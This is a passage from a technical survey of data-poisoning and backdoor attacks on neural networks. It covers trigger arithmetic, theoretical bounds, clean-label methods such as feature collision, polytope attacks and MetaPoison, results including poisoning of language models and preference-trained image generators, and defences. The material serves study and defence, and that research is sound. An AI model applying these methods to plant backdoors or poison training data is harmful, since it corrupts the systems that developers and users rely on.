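$$\Delta\cdot\phi(x)=c\,\phi(p)\cdot\phi(x)=c\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the features of $x$ and those of $p$. If all the inputs in the table start with a score of +4, the results are:

| Input | Cosine with $p$ | Change in score | New score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned example | 1 | −6 | −2 | Ship |
| A near copy of it | 0.95 | −5.7 | −1.7 | Ship |
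| A frog with some of the same features | 0.5 | −3 | +1 | Frog |
| A frog with very different features | 0.1 | −0.6 | +3.4 | Frog |

An input with a clean score of +4 changes its label if its cosine with $p$ is above 4/6, or about 0.67. If training had stopped when the score of $p$ had reached −0.5, the change would have been −4.5 and the limit 0.89. The more confident the network is in the wrong answer, the less similar to $p$ an input has to be for its label to change. Inputs that start close to the decision boundary also change label more easily. A frog with a clean score of +0.5 would become a "ship" at any cosine above 0.08.

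The same arithmetic applies when an attacker can't choose labels and instead uses a real ship image with features close to the target frog's.

The calculation ignores the effect of training on the clean data. If frogs typically had a cosine of 0.8 with one another, it would predict that one wrong label makes the network classify most frogs as ships. In real training, every clean frog classified as a ship would raise the loss and push the weights back. To fit both the wrong label and the clean ones, training has to find something in $\phi(p)$ that clean frogs lack. If every clean training example had to keep its exact score, $\Delta$ would have to be at right angles to all of their features. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) provides some evidence that networks do something like this. It found that while networks memorised wrong labels, the gradients in the last layer began to vary along directions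 that had previously been weak or unused.

However, a final layer may have no unused directions, especially if there are many more training examples than features. The calculation also assumes that features stay fixed, but training all of a network's layers can change the features of the poisoned example. Feldman and Zhang took a network trained on all of CIFAR-100, froze its earlier layers and trained 4,000 new final layers on random subsets of the images. Only 38 of the 50,000 training images had a memorisation value above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. The frozen layers had already been trained on every image and gave the memorised ones features close to those of other images with the same label, so most of the memorising had happened before the final layer.

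The pattern was different in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025), which trained BERT, a language network, to classify film reviews with 10% of the labels wrong. The final features of the mislabelled reviews were often closer to those of their true class than to those of their labelled class. If features stay near the true class, the final layer has to store more of the wrong answer. The two studies used different data, networks and measures, so it is hard to tell which is the better guide to a targeted attack.

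### How a shared trigger becomes a rule

The second calculation starts from $m$ poisoned images of different things, all with the label "ship" and all carrying the same trigger. Suppose the features of image $i$ are $u_i+a\,v$. The vector $u_i$ stands for the content of the image and has length 1, and the contents of different images are at right angles to each other. The vector $v$ is the direction of the trigger, also of length 1 and at right angles to all the contents, and $a$ is the trigger's strength. Training has to change the score of every poisoned image by $c$, and the smallest change in the weights that does so is

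$$\Delta=\frac{c}{1+ma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(u_i+a\,v).$$

Each image's own content changes its score by 1 unit, and the weights that all $m$ images have added along $v$ change it by another $ma^2$ units. The total change must equal $c$, so one unit is $c/(1+ma^2)$.

A new image with the trigger shares nothing with the poisoned images except $v$. Its score changes by

$$c\cdot\frac{ma^2}{1+ma^2}.$$

A poisoned image without its trigger keeps only the effect of its own content, which is $c/(1+ma^2)$. With a faint trigger of strength $a=0.3$, the shares are:

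| Poisoned images | Share of the change on a new image with the trigger | Share on a poisoned image without its trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 92% |
| 10 | 47% | 53% |
| 100 | 90% | 10% |

When a network is trained on one poisoned image, it memorizes that image, and the trigger alone has almost no effect. With a hundred poisoned images, the same training procedure teaches the network the trigger, which then works almost regardless of the image it appears in. The trigger's effect builds up because every poisoned image contributes to it, whereas the content of each image helps the network fit only that image.

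If a new image has a clean score of +4 and $c$ is −6, its score must shift by more than two thirds of $c$ for it to be classified as a "ship". For $a=0.3$, this takes 23 poisoned images. With a trigger twice as strong, it takes six.

Feldman's definition also applies to the poisoned examples. Suppose there are 100 of them and the developer removes one before training. The other 99 still give that image about 90% of the change, so the network calls it a ship anyway. Its memorisation value is therefore zero, and by this measure the network has learned a rule rather than memorised the image. If there are only ten poisoned examples, the other nine give the removed image 45% of the change, which leaves its score at +1.3. The network then calls it a ship only if it was in the training set, so its memorisation value is 1, and each of the ten images counts as memorised.

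A network learns wrong labels that have nothing in common at the end of training, but if it learns a backdoor as a rule, it should be able to do so sooner. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a comparison of many attacks and defences, confirms this for most attacks. The loss on poisoned examples usually fell faster than the loss on clean ones, and the difference grew with the poisoning fraction and the strength of the trigger. BadNets, an early and well-known attack that puts a small patch on each poisoned image, was an exception. The loss on its poisoned examples sometimes fell more slowly than on clean ones, yet the network still learned the backdoor, so fast learning is not a defining feature of backdoors.

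If the trigger has strength $a$ in the poisoned images and $b$ in the test image, the share becomes $mab/(1+ma^2)$. For 100 poisoned images and a test trigger of strength 0.3, raising the strength in training from 0.3 to 1 lowers the share from 90% to 30%, because a stronger trigger makes the poisoned images easier to fit and the weights move less. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) develops a theory of this effect for high-dimensional data, in which the attacker chooses the training trigger freely but can use only a trigger of limited size at test time, such as a sticker on a stop sign. The formula is also consistent with the results of Chen and colleagues, whose random-noise pattern on faces worked far better when it was stronger in the test images than in the poisoned ones.

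### What changes with clean data and learned features

The second calculation again leaves out clean data and changing features. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) includes both in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The data have two classes, each forming a bell-shaped cloud. The attacker takes a small part of one class, shifts it in the direction of the trigger and changes its label.

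For a linear classifier with fixed features, let $q$ be the poisoning fraction and $A$ the strength of the trigger relative to the natural variation of the data in that direction. When $q$ is small and the trigger is at right angles to the difference between the classes, the effect of the attack depends on

$$\frac{qA^2}{1+qA^2}.$$

This has the same form as the share in the illustration, but with the poisoning fraction in place of the number of poisoned images, because the clean data differ. In Seddik and Seddik's model, clean examples also vary in the trigger's direction, so each one limits how much the weights change in that direction, and adding more limits the change further. In the illustration, clean examples have no component in that direction, so adding more makes no difference.

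Seddik and Seddik then add one squared term to the classifier, aligned with the trigger, as a stand-in for a network that learns its own features. The effect now depends on $qA^4$. To get the same effect with a hundredth of the poisoned examples, an attacker would need a trigger ten times as strong against the linear classifier, but only about three times as strong against the one with the squared term. On data imitating handwritten 3s and 8s, with 1% of one digit's examples poisoned (about 50 in a training set of 10,000), the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the squared term and 15% without it. They also trained ordinary networks with either nearly frozen features or features that could change, and the attack consistently worked with a weaker trigger on the networks that learned features.

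Learning features makes a faint trigger more effective than in the linear illustration. The size of the gain is less certain, because Seddik and Seddik fix the squared term in the direction that helps the attacker most. When training set the direction instead, it reached 60% to 95% of the best possible match.

They also say their theory explains the finding by Souly and colleagues that about 250 poisoned documents can be enough for language models of very different sizes. The theory explains only part of that finding. If the clean data grow twentyfold and the number of poisoned examples stays the same, the trigger must still be about twice as strong according to the theory, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger phrase throughout.

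### Whether a backdoor is also memorisation

Manoj and Blum (2021) prove in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* that a backdoor is possible only if the model has some "memorization capacity". This seems to contradict the view that attacks on a single input make a network memorise, while backdoors make it generalise.

Manoj and Blum note that they use "memorisation" in a different sense from Feldman and Zhang, who studied the memorisation of training data. Manoj and Blum's definition starts with a classifier that labels all real data correctly, and considers sets of inputs that practically never occur in real data. The memorisation capacity is the largest number of such sets, with no overlap between them, to which the same type of model can give any combination of labels while still agreeing with the first classifier on real data. For example, if real emails never contain a certain invisible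 character, one such set could be all spam emails with that character added. Labelling that whole set "legitimate" would count as memorising one set, even though it contains endless emails that the filter has never seen.

An attacker can provably plant a backdoor if the model can memorise at least one set of triggered inputs. If it can't memorise any, no backdoor meets the proof's conditions. These conditions are strict. One is that some available classifier fits all the clean and poisoned examples without error.

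In a linear classifier, if inputs have $d$ numbers but real data vary in only $s$ directions, the capacity is at least $d-s$, and each unused direction can hold a trigger. If real data fill a solid region of the space, the capacity is zero for inputs within that region, because any change to the boundary there would also change the labels of some real inputs.

Another of Manoj and Blum's examples shows that storing a single wrong answer also uses this capacity. The inputs are points between 0 and 1, and a classifier can switch its label a limited number of times along the line. To give one point the wrong label, it has to switch just before the point and switch back just after it. Each wrong answer uses two switches, so a classifier with 20 spare switches can store ten. Capacity in their sense therefore doesn't distinguish a stored answer from a backdoor, since both are additions to an otherwise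 correct classifier. The added set contains one input for a stored answer and every input with the trigger for a backdoor.

Manoj and Blum's guarantee for the attacker depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on the poisoning fraction. If the attacker wants at most a share $\varepsilon$ of triggered inputs to escape, with probability $1-\delta$, the number is of the order of

$$\frac{V+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

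where $V$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many inputs a type of model can label in every possible way. The number of clean examples does not appear. However, the guarantee is very cautious. For a linear classifier with 1,000 features and $\varepsilon=1\%$, it comes to about 100,000 poisoned examples, leaving out constant factors.

Manoj and Blum also prove that, under certain assumptions, learning a classifier that resists every allowed trigger takes about as much data as finding and removing enough of the poisoned examples.

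Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, treat a backdoor as an ordinary learning problem. The developer's data are a mixture of clean examples and a share $q$ of poisoned ones, all shifted by the same trigger. If a network does well on this mixture, it should also do well on new inputs from either part, but this guarantee is weaker when the poisoned part is small. If the network has an average error of $r$ on the mixture, its error on triggered inputs can be as high as $r/q$, plus a term for the overlap between clean and triggered data. With $r=0.1\%$ and a poisoning fraction of 5%, or 2,500 images in 50,000, the trigger fails on at most 2% of inputs that carry it, apart from the overlap term. With one poisoned image in 50,000, the limit is 5,000%, so the network could do very well on the mixture and have learned nothing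 about the trigger.

This supports the distinction between rules and stored answers, because the analysis guarantees a rule only when poisoned examples make up a sizeable share of the data. Wang and colleagues leave open whether a few examples can also produce one, and suspect that the answer depends on the data and the learning method. They mention the nearest-neighbour method, which classifies an input by a vote among the most similar training examples. If only the most similar example votes, a mislabelled frog changes the answer only for its closest copies. If fifteen examples vote, the other fourteen will usually outvote it, even on the target itself.

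The overlap term explains why the direction of a trigger matters. Wang and colleagues prove that, among triggers of equal size, the best one for the attacker points in the direction in which clean data vary least. If clean data do not vary in some direction, even a tiny trigger in that direction is enough, given sufficient data and a fixed poisoning fraction. They also tested different trigger sizes on CIFAR-10 by changing the pixel value of a three-by-three-pixel patch, with 5% of the training images (2,500) poisoned. On a scale of 0 to 255, a patch with a pixel value of 1 worked on 51% of triggered images, and one with a value of 30 worked on 99%. A trigger that stands out from the clean data also interferes less with them, and accuracy on clean images rose from 82% with the fainter patch to 93% with the stronger one.

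*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) answers part of the open question by proving that a single poisoned example can plant a general backdoor. The attacker picks a random direction, makes the poisoned example a very long vector in that direction, and later adds a multiple of that vector to any input that should get the attacker's label. The illustration above gives the same result. With one poisoned image and a trigger of strength $a$, the share on a new triggered image is $a^2/(1+a^2)$, which is 8% at strength 0.3 and 90% at strength 3.

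The poisoned example may have to be extremely large. For a linear classifier trained on $n$ examples, the length used in the proof is roughly the product of $n$, the largest cosine between the poisoned example and any clean example, and the length of the longest clean example. With 50,000 examples and cosines of up to 0.1, the poisoned example would be about 5,000 times as long as the longest clean example, which is too long for an image with a normal range of pixel values. If the attacker knows a direction in which the clean data have no component, the required length no longer grows with $n$, and the poisoned classifier gives the same outputs on clean inputs as one trained without the poison. Peinemann and colleagues reached attack success rates of 100% on standard datasets with much smaller poisoned examples than the proof requires, but they did not study whether a filter would detect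 those examples.

Whether a network learns a general rule or stores a separate answer for each poisoned example depends on which features it uses to fit those examples, and on which other inputs share those features. One example can be enough to teach a rule, while ten examples with a faint trigger may each be stored separately. A particular photograph of a frog shares most of its distinctive features only with near copies, so a wrong answer tied to those features has few other inputs to affect. If the network relies on a trigger instead, the wrong answer can spread to other inputs, because an attacker can add the trigger to any of them.

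## Poisoning one input when the features are fixed

When an attacker adds a copy of the target input to the training set with a wrong label, almost all of the effect comes from the label. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) measured this on models that predict a table row's label from other, labelled rows. Adding one exact copy of the target row with a wrong label changed most of the previously correct predictions, and adding a few copies changed nearly all of them. Adding the same copy with its true label changed almost none.

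An attacker who can't set labels therefore needs an image that a person would label "ship" but whose features are close to those of the target frog. A copy of the frog wouldn't help, because a person would label it "frog" and so reinforce the right answer.

Such an image works best against a developer who keeps the earlier layers frozen, because training then cannot separate its features from the target's. With those layers frozen, the lower level of the two-level problem described earlier involves only fitting a linear classifier instead of training a whole network.

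### Estimating the effect of one training image

The first attack of this kind on an accurate neural network came from Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. An influence function is a tool from statistics that estimates how a trained model would change if one training example were slightly different, without retraining the model. Let $z=(x,y)$ be a training example, $z_t$ the target input with its true label, and $n$ the number of training examples. If the attacker changes the pixels of $x$ by a small amount $\delta$, the loss on the target changes by approximately

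$$-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z_t)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\big[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta \ell(z)\big]\,\delta.$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The term in square brackets converts a change in the example's pixels into a change in its gradient with respect to the weights. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse converts the change in gradient into a change in the weights, taking into account how the other examples constrain them. The remaining gradient converts the change in the weights into a change in the target's loss. The attack changes the pixels in small steps, each in the direction that raises that loss fastest, and retrains the final layer after each step.

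Koh and Liang froze the earlier layers of Inception and trained the final layer on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. The network classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. They could reverse the answer on 335 of those 591 images (57%) by altering a single training image (0.06% of the set) for each. Altering two training images per test image raised the rate to 77%, and altering ten (0.6%) reversed the answer on all but one.

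The changes to the images were invisible. Koh and Liang required each altered image to keep the same 8-bit pixel values as the original, so saving it as an ordinary image file would erase the change. Shafahi and colleagues, who repeated the set-up, give the limit as 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. Measured in pixels, the change was less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but measured in features it was about as large as the corresponding distance. A defender who inspects features might therefore notice the altered images.

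Ambiguous training images were the most effective to alter. One contained both a dog and a fish, and the network was only 77% confident of its label, compared with at least 90% for every other training image. Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder as the training set grows, which fits the factor $1/n$ in the formula.

The method assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that the model changes only a little. The first assumption is reasonable for a final layer on its own, but not for a whole network. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that influence estimates were fairly accurate in small networks and often wrong in very deep and wide ones. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) still calls influence-based poisoning of deep networks an open challenge. Infusion, a recent attempt, uses influence functions to choose and alter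 training examples. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), Infusion changes behaviour reliably only in vision models, and its effect on language models fades with longer training.

### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues did without the influence calculation and worked on the features directly. Their attacker picks a base image $x_b$ from the class of the attacker's label. To have a fish classified as a dog, for example, the attacker starts with a photograph of a dog. The poisoned image is then

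$$p=\operatorname*{argmin}_{x}\ \|\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-x_b\|^2.$$

The first term is the squared distance between the features of the poisoned image and those of the target, so making it small brings the two together in the space where the final layer draws its boundary. The second term is the squared pixel distance from the base image, which keeps the picture looking like a dog so that a person will label it "dog". A larger $\beta$ keeps the picture closer to the base image but leaves its features further from the target's. Neither term involves the developer's training data, so the attacker doesn't need to know any of it.

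Both terms can be small at once because tiny changes in pixels can move a network's features a long way, as they do in adversarial examples. The search stopped after a fixed number of steps or once the poisoned image's features were within 3 units of the target's. Three units was the smallest distance between the features of any two training images.

A network trained on clean data would classify the poisoned image as a fish. Training on it with the label "dog" turns the boundary until the image is on the dog side. If a positive score means "dog" and the poisoned image ends up with a score of $s$, the target's score is

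$$w\cdot\phi(x_t)+b = s + w\cdot e,\qquad e=\phi(x_t)-\phi(p).$$

The last term can lower the score by at most $\|w\|\,\|e\|$. The model therefore labels the target a "dog" whenever the distance between its features and those of the poisoned image is less than $s/\|w\|$, the poisoned image's distance from the boundary. In the cosine calculation above, a near copy of the poisoned example changed its label for the same reason, but here only the features of the two images are similar. The training loss contains no term for the target, so only clean fish images with similar features can keep it labeled a fish.

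Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on the same frozen network and the same two classes as Koh and Liang. They removed test images that also appeared in the training set, because those would have made some attacks trivial. This left 1,099 targets, 698 dogs and 401 fish. For each target, one poisoned image among the 1,801 training examples was enough to cause the error. The poisoned networks gave the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%. Test accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and 0.4 at most. The attack also succeeded every time when no pixel could change by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, and in a test on 100 targets with cats as a third class.

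The final layer's weights turned by an average of 23 degrees compared with a clean network, mostly during the first pass through the data, so the attack may work even if the developer's training settings are poor. Accuracy fell only slightly despite this large turn because the features have 2,048 dimensions, and the boundary can turn in directions in which the clean images hardly differ. Some of the turn may be chance, since each final layer started from random weights.

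Shafahi and colleagues point out that a 100% success rate is not generally possible. In their experiment, the final layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit. Each example acts as one equation, so with more weights than examples and no duplicate images, training can fit them all. The poisoned image is then certain to get its label, whatever the clean images look like. Adding cats as a third class made fitting even easier, because it raised the number of weights to 6,144 while the training set grew to only about 2,700 images. An attacker would not have this guarantee against a two-class model trained on 50,000 images.

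The attacker needs to know the frozen network exactly. Shafahi and colleagues consider this reasonable, because many developers build on the same few public networks. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) uses feature collision to exploit this practice in systems that train image generators on people's preferences. These systems rely on a frozen image encoder, so the attacker can make a harmless-looking picture whose features match those of a harmful concept. Training on that picture teaches the system to reward the harmful concept when a prompt contains a trigger.

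### Surrounding the target

If the developer uses a different network, an image that matches the target in the attacker's copy may not match it in the developer's. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, tried to solve this by making the poisoned images match the target in many surrogate networks at once, but found that this left the search too little freedom. Each image had to match hundreds or thousands of feature values per network, and the search often did this by drawing the target into the picture. When the target was a fish and the base images showed hooks, a fish's tail appeared in one of the hook pictures and almost a whole fish in another, which a human labeller would probably notice.

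Their own attack, Convex Polytope, uses several poisoned images $p_1,\dots,p_k$, none of which has to match the target. Instead, the target's features should be a weighted average of theirs:

$$\phi(x_t)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j\,\phi(p_j),\qquad c_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j=1.$$

The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the poisoned images. For two images it is the line segment between them, and for three it is a triangle. Zhu and colleagues prove that the target lies in the hull if and only if every linear classifier that gives all the poisoned images the attacker's label also gives that label to the target.

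The first half of the proof is short. Because the coefficients add up to 1, the target's score is the same weighted average of the poisoned images' scores:

$$w\cdot\phi(x_t)+b=\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j\,\big(w\cdot\phi(p_j)+b\big).$$

An average of positive numbers is positive. For example, if two poisoned images have scores of +1 and +3 and the target lies halfway between them, the target's score is +2, however far the two images are from it. Conversely, if the target is outside the hull, a boundary drawn between the target and the nearest point of the hull puts every poisoned image on the attacker's side and the target on the other.

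The attacker doesn't know the developer's features $\phi$, so the attack looks for images that surround the target in $m$ surrogate networks $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m$. It minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|\phi_i(x_t)-\sum_j c_j^{(i)}\phi_i(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi_i(x_t)\|^2}$$

while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of the base image. The coefficients can differ from network to network, so the target may lie in a different part of the hull in each. This is a much looser requirement than a collision.

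Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10. They trained the networks on 48,000 images, and the developer then trained a new final layer on 500 others. To have a frog classified as a ship, the attacker altered five of the 50 ships in the developer's training set, a poisoning fraction of 1%. Pixels could change by up to a tenth of their full range. The attacker had 18 surrogate networks of six designs. During the search, dropout randomly switched off some of their neurons, so each step used slightly different networks.

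The experiments targeted 50 frog images, one at a time, on eight victim networks. Six of the networks shared a design with the surrogates but had different weights, and the other two had designs the attacker had not used. Convex Polytope succeeded in about half or more of the attacks on most of the networks, while colliding images made with the same surrogates never had a success rate above 50%.

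This advantage may depend on the number of poisoned images. When Schwarzschild and colleagues let the attacker poison 250 of 2,500 images and use several surrogates, collisions succeeded against unknown networks in 69% of runs and Convex Polytope in 37%.

### Centring the target

Convex Polytope has no reason to improve its images once the target is just inside the hull, because its objective is then already zero. The target tends to end up near the edge, where a small difference between the surrogates and the developer's network can put it outside. In Bullseye Polytope, Aghakhani and colleagues therefore make all the coefficients equal. Their objective for each surrogate, apart from the scaling, is

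$$\Big\|\phi_i(x_t)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\phi_i(p_j)\Big\|^2,$$

which is smallest when the target is at the centre of the poisoned images.

A made-up example shows one benefit of equal coefficients. Suppose that after training, the final layer gives four of five poisoned images a score of +1 but fails to fit the fifth, which scores −1. A target at the centre of the five images has a coefficient of 0.2 for each, so its score is +0.6 and it still gets the attacker's label. If the fifth image instead has a coefficient of 0.6 and the others have 0.1 each, the target's score is −0.2 and the attack fails.

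The coefficients in Convex Polytope were uneven. Aghakhani and colleagues measured their entropy at about 1.70 bits, roughly that of three equal coefficients; five equal coefficients would give 2.32 bits. They also tried nine sets of fixed but unequal coefficients, to check that centring mattered and not just fixing the coefficients in advance. The more unequal sets generally did worse, especially on networks of unfamiliar design.

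Fixing the coefficients also saves much computation. With 18 surrogates and five poisoned images, Convex Polytope took about 17 hours on a graphics processor and spent about 15 of them finding the coefficients. The table compares the two attacks on frogs with the final layer trained on 500 images, averaged over the eight victim networks. The success rates are for 800-step searches.

| | Convex Polytope | Bullseye Polytope |
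|---|---|---|
| Success with 5 poisoned images (1%) | 37.25% | 42.5% |
| Success with 10 poisoned images (2%) | 51.25% | 57.75% |
| Time for 10 images, 800 steps | 603 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Time for 5 images, 4,000 steps | 1,002 minutes | 47 minutes |

A variant that averages over several random dropout patterns beat Convex Polytope by an average of 7.44 percentage points over the search. The difference was 26.75 points when the developer also briefly retrained the earlier layers. With frozen features, speed may be the more important gain, since it lets an attacker add poisoned images in almost no extra time.

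Adding poisoned images helped the attack, though it did not bring their centre closer to the target. With three poisoned images, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 28% of the time. When an attack failed, it was usually because clean frog images in the training set had features so close to the target's that the final layer kept the target in the right class. Adding poisoned ship images near the target makes them more likely to outnumber those frog images.

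With five images, the success rate rose from 4.5% when pixels could change by 1% of their range to 33% at 3% and 42.5% at 10%, with no clear gain beyond that. Aghakhani and colleagues acknowledge that the images are noticeably noisy at 10%, so a careful labeller might reject them. A single colliding image always worked on Inception under a limit close to 1%. There, the attacker knew the exact network, had only two classes to deal with, and could alter photographs with far more pixels than CIFAR-10's 32 by 32.

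The choice to turn frogs into ships also favoured the attack. Aghakhani and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of classes, with five targets per pair and eight victim networks, and the attack succeeded 40.83% of the time on average. It turned frogs into ships in 35 of 40 cases and ships into frogs in none. But over the full set of 50 frogs, the success rate was 47.25%, so the result also varies considerably with the target.

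### Which assumption fails first

Each attack relies on a different set of assumptions about the developer, whose network and training it is trying to predict.

| Attack | What the attacker has to know | What else has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | The frozen network and the training data | The loss has a single minimum, and the model changes only a little |
| Feature collision | The exact frozen network | The final layer fits the poisoned image |
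| Convex Polytope | Networks with similar features | The target lies in or near the hull, and the final layer fits all the poisoned images |
| Bullseye Polytope | Networks with similar features | The target lies near the centre, and the poisoned images have a positive score on average |

The least realistic assumption in the influence-function attack is that the attacker knows the training data. Computing $H$ requires every training example, and the attacker has to retrain the final layer on all of them after each step. Someone who posts images on the web and waits for a company to collect them can't do either, but could make a colliding image.

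The first weakness of the other attacks is that they depend on the attacker knowing the features. In the test by Schwarzschild and colleagues described earlier, Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 85% to 8.5% when the developer's network had a different design from the attacker's. With the attacker's own network, feature collision had worked in 22% of runs and Convex Polytope in 33%. Aghakhani and colleagues then tried the same poisoned images on a network that had the same design but was trained separately. The success rates were 6% for feature collision, 7% for Convex Polytope and 10% for Bullseye Polytope, so knowing the design without the weights helped very little.

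Using many surrogates recovers part of the loss, but in the main results for both polytope attacks, the attacker trained the surrogates on the same images as the developer's network. When the two sets of images did not overlap, both attacks succeeded only 20% to 25% of the time, and centring the target barely helped.

The guarantee for Convex Polytope requires the victim network to fit every poisoned image, which doesn't always happen. Zhu and colleagues argue that a "rational" developer will train until the network fits every example, since accuracy on new images often keeps improving after that point, and they chose training settings that would achieve this fit. But in tests by Aghakhani and colleagues with five poisoned images per attack, the victim networks gave only 84% of the poisoned images their training label.

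All of these attacks also require the poisoned images to stay in the training set. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested a filter that compares each training image with a small set of images that experts verified as clean or poisoned. Against feature collision and Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10, the filter found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and kept the attack success rate at or below 5%.

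A developer can also disrupt the attack without looking for poison, by training the earlier layers along with the last. Training can then move a poisoned dog image's features back among those of other dogs while leaving the target fish's features where they were, so a single colliding image no longer works.

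## Poisoning one input when the whole network is trained

Shafahi and colleagues also tried feature collision while training every layer of a scaled-down AlexNet, which classified CIFAR-10 test images with 74.5% accuracy. They altered a picture of a frog until its features overlapped with those of a target airplane, added it to the training set and trained the network further. The network still classified the airplane correctly.

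This further training moved the poisoned frog's features from among those of the airplanes back to those of the frogs, while the target's features stayed with the airplanes. The final layer's decision boundary barely rotated, unlike in the frozen network.

The collision depends on a flaw in the early layers, which turn tiny changes in the pixels of a frog into the features of an airplane. Training those layers on the altered picture with the label "frog" corrects the flaw. As the network learns the poisoned image, the image's features move away from the target's. Shafahi and colleagues therefore concluded that one poisoned image may not be enough, even for a target that looks unlike the rest of its class.

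### Fifty images that contain part of the target

Their remedy was to put some of the target into the poisoned images. They blended the target $x_t$ with a base image $x_b$ from the class of the attacker's label,

$$0.3\,x_t+0.7\,x_b,$$

and then searched for a collision starting from the blend. Training can't remove this overlap as easily, because the poisoned image really does contain a faint copy of the target. The network could still find some detail that separates one such image from the target, so Shafahi and colleagues used about 50 images made from different base images. To resist the attack, the network would have to find features that separate the target from all of them at once.

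With 50 poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000 (0.1%), about 60% of attacks made the network classify a bird as a dog. Each rate comes from only 30 runs. The success rate rose with the number of poisoned images and was lower when the target made up 20% of the blend. For airplanes and frogs, the success rate was 53% with randomly chosen airplanes and 70% with the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. The attack failed without any one of the collision search, the blending or the variety of base images.

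Here too, the boundary rotated by only a fraction of a degree. The features of the target and the poisoned images moved across it together.

Shafahi and colleagues started this network with weights from 200 passes through clean data, then trained it on the poisoned data for only ten more, at a very low learning rate. The attacker knew the starting weights and designed the images for them. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that this amounts to an attacker who can change the training set only for the last few passes. The attacker also risks a person noticing the blending. Shafahi and colleagues found it hard to see for some targets, and the dogs blended with a bird looked less altered than the frogs blended with an airplane.

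### Looking a few training steps ahead

If the developer starts with random weights, the attacker has no fixed features to aim at. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) therefore went back to the two-level problem described earlier. Solving it exactly would mean working out how each pixel affects the outcome of about 100,000 training steps, so they followed only two steps at a time.

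Let $L$ be the training loss on the clean examples $D_c$ and the poisoned examples $D_p$ together. Starting from weights $\theta_0$, the attacker simulates two steps of the developer's training,

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta L(\theta_0),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta L(\theta_1),$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of a step. The attacker then measures the loss $\ell(f_{\theta_2}(x_t),y_p)$, which is low if the network gives the target the attacker's label. The poisoned pixels affect $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, so the chain rule gives the effect of each pixel on this loss. The attacker changes the pixels a little in the direction that lowers it, and starts again.

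Poisoned images designed in this way for one network worked only on that network at that point in its training. Huang and colleagues therefore used 24 networks at different stages, the first barely trained and the last after more than 20 passes through the data. They averaged the loss over all 24 before each change to the pixels. Between changes, every network trained for one more pass, and any network that reached the end of the range restarted with new random weights. The attack was ineffective with a single network. Restarting with new weights raised the success rate from 51% to 60% in a comparison over 100 trained networks.

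Looking one step ahead gave worse results than looking two steps ahead, but looking further helped little. Anything from two to nine steps did about equally well, and twelve did slightly better. Huang and colleagues argue that most of the useful information is in the first steps, and that an exact calculation for one training run would fit the chance details of that run.

Two training steps also never changed the target's label during the search. Huang and colleagues used a loss that is below zero only when the network gives the target the attacker's label. Averaged over the 24 networks, this loss fell from about 9 to about 4 and stayed there. Networks later trained on the poisoned images still misclassified the target, because the small effect of each step added up over thousands of steps. For one target bird, Huang and colleagues trained 72 networks on clean data, 72 with 250 poisoned dog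 images (0.5%) and 72 with 2,500 (5%). The loss started at the same level in all three groups, then rose to about 12 on clean data, stayed near zero with 250 poisoned images and fell to about −6 with 2,500.

Huang and colleagues say this was the first clean-label attack to succeed on deep networks trained from scratch. With 500 poisoned images (1% of the training data), the attack succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the network and the pair of classes. For dogs and birds, a 20-layer network gave the target image the attacker's label 72% of the time, whereas feature collision had a 0% success rate with any number of poisoned images. Each rate comes from ten target images and six networks per target. The success rate fell most between 500 and 50 poisoned images, but some attacks still worked with five, and occasionally with one.

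When they repeated the earlier experiment on the pretrained AlexNet, about 25 poisoned images (0.05%) gave 100% success without any blending. In an example with five poisoned images, none collided with the target or even lay among images of its class, yet training pushed the target across the boundary. A collision is therefore only one way to cause the error, so a defence that looks for collisions may miss other attacks.

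Since the attack minimises the target's loss directly, the poisoned images don't have to come from the class of the attacker's label. In one test, Huang and colleagues altered pictures of birds so that a network would fail to recognise a target bird, as someone might alter their own photographs to avoid recognition later. Every network misclassified the target, but this took 5,000 poisoned images, all the birds in the training set. The attacker also did not choose which wrong label the target received.

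The main results come from networks trained without weight decay or data augmentation (training on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of each image). The 20-layer networks reached only about 80% accuracy on clean images. Adding augmentation weakened the attack somewhat but did not stop it. Huang and colleagues also uploaded poisoned data to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a classifier for its customers without revealing the network's design. With 250 poisoned images, the attack succeeded more than 15% of the time across 20 classifiers.

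### Matching the target's gradient

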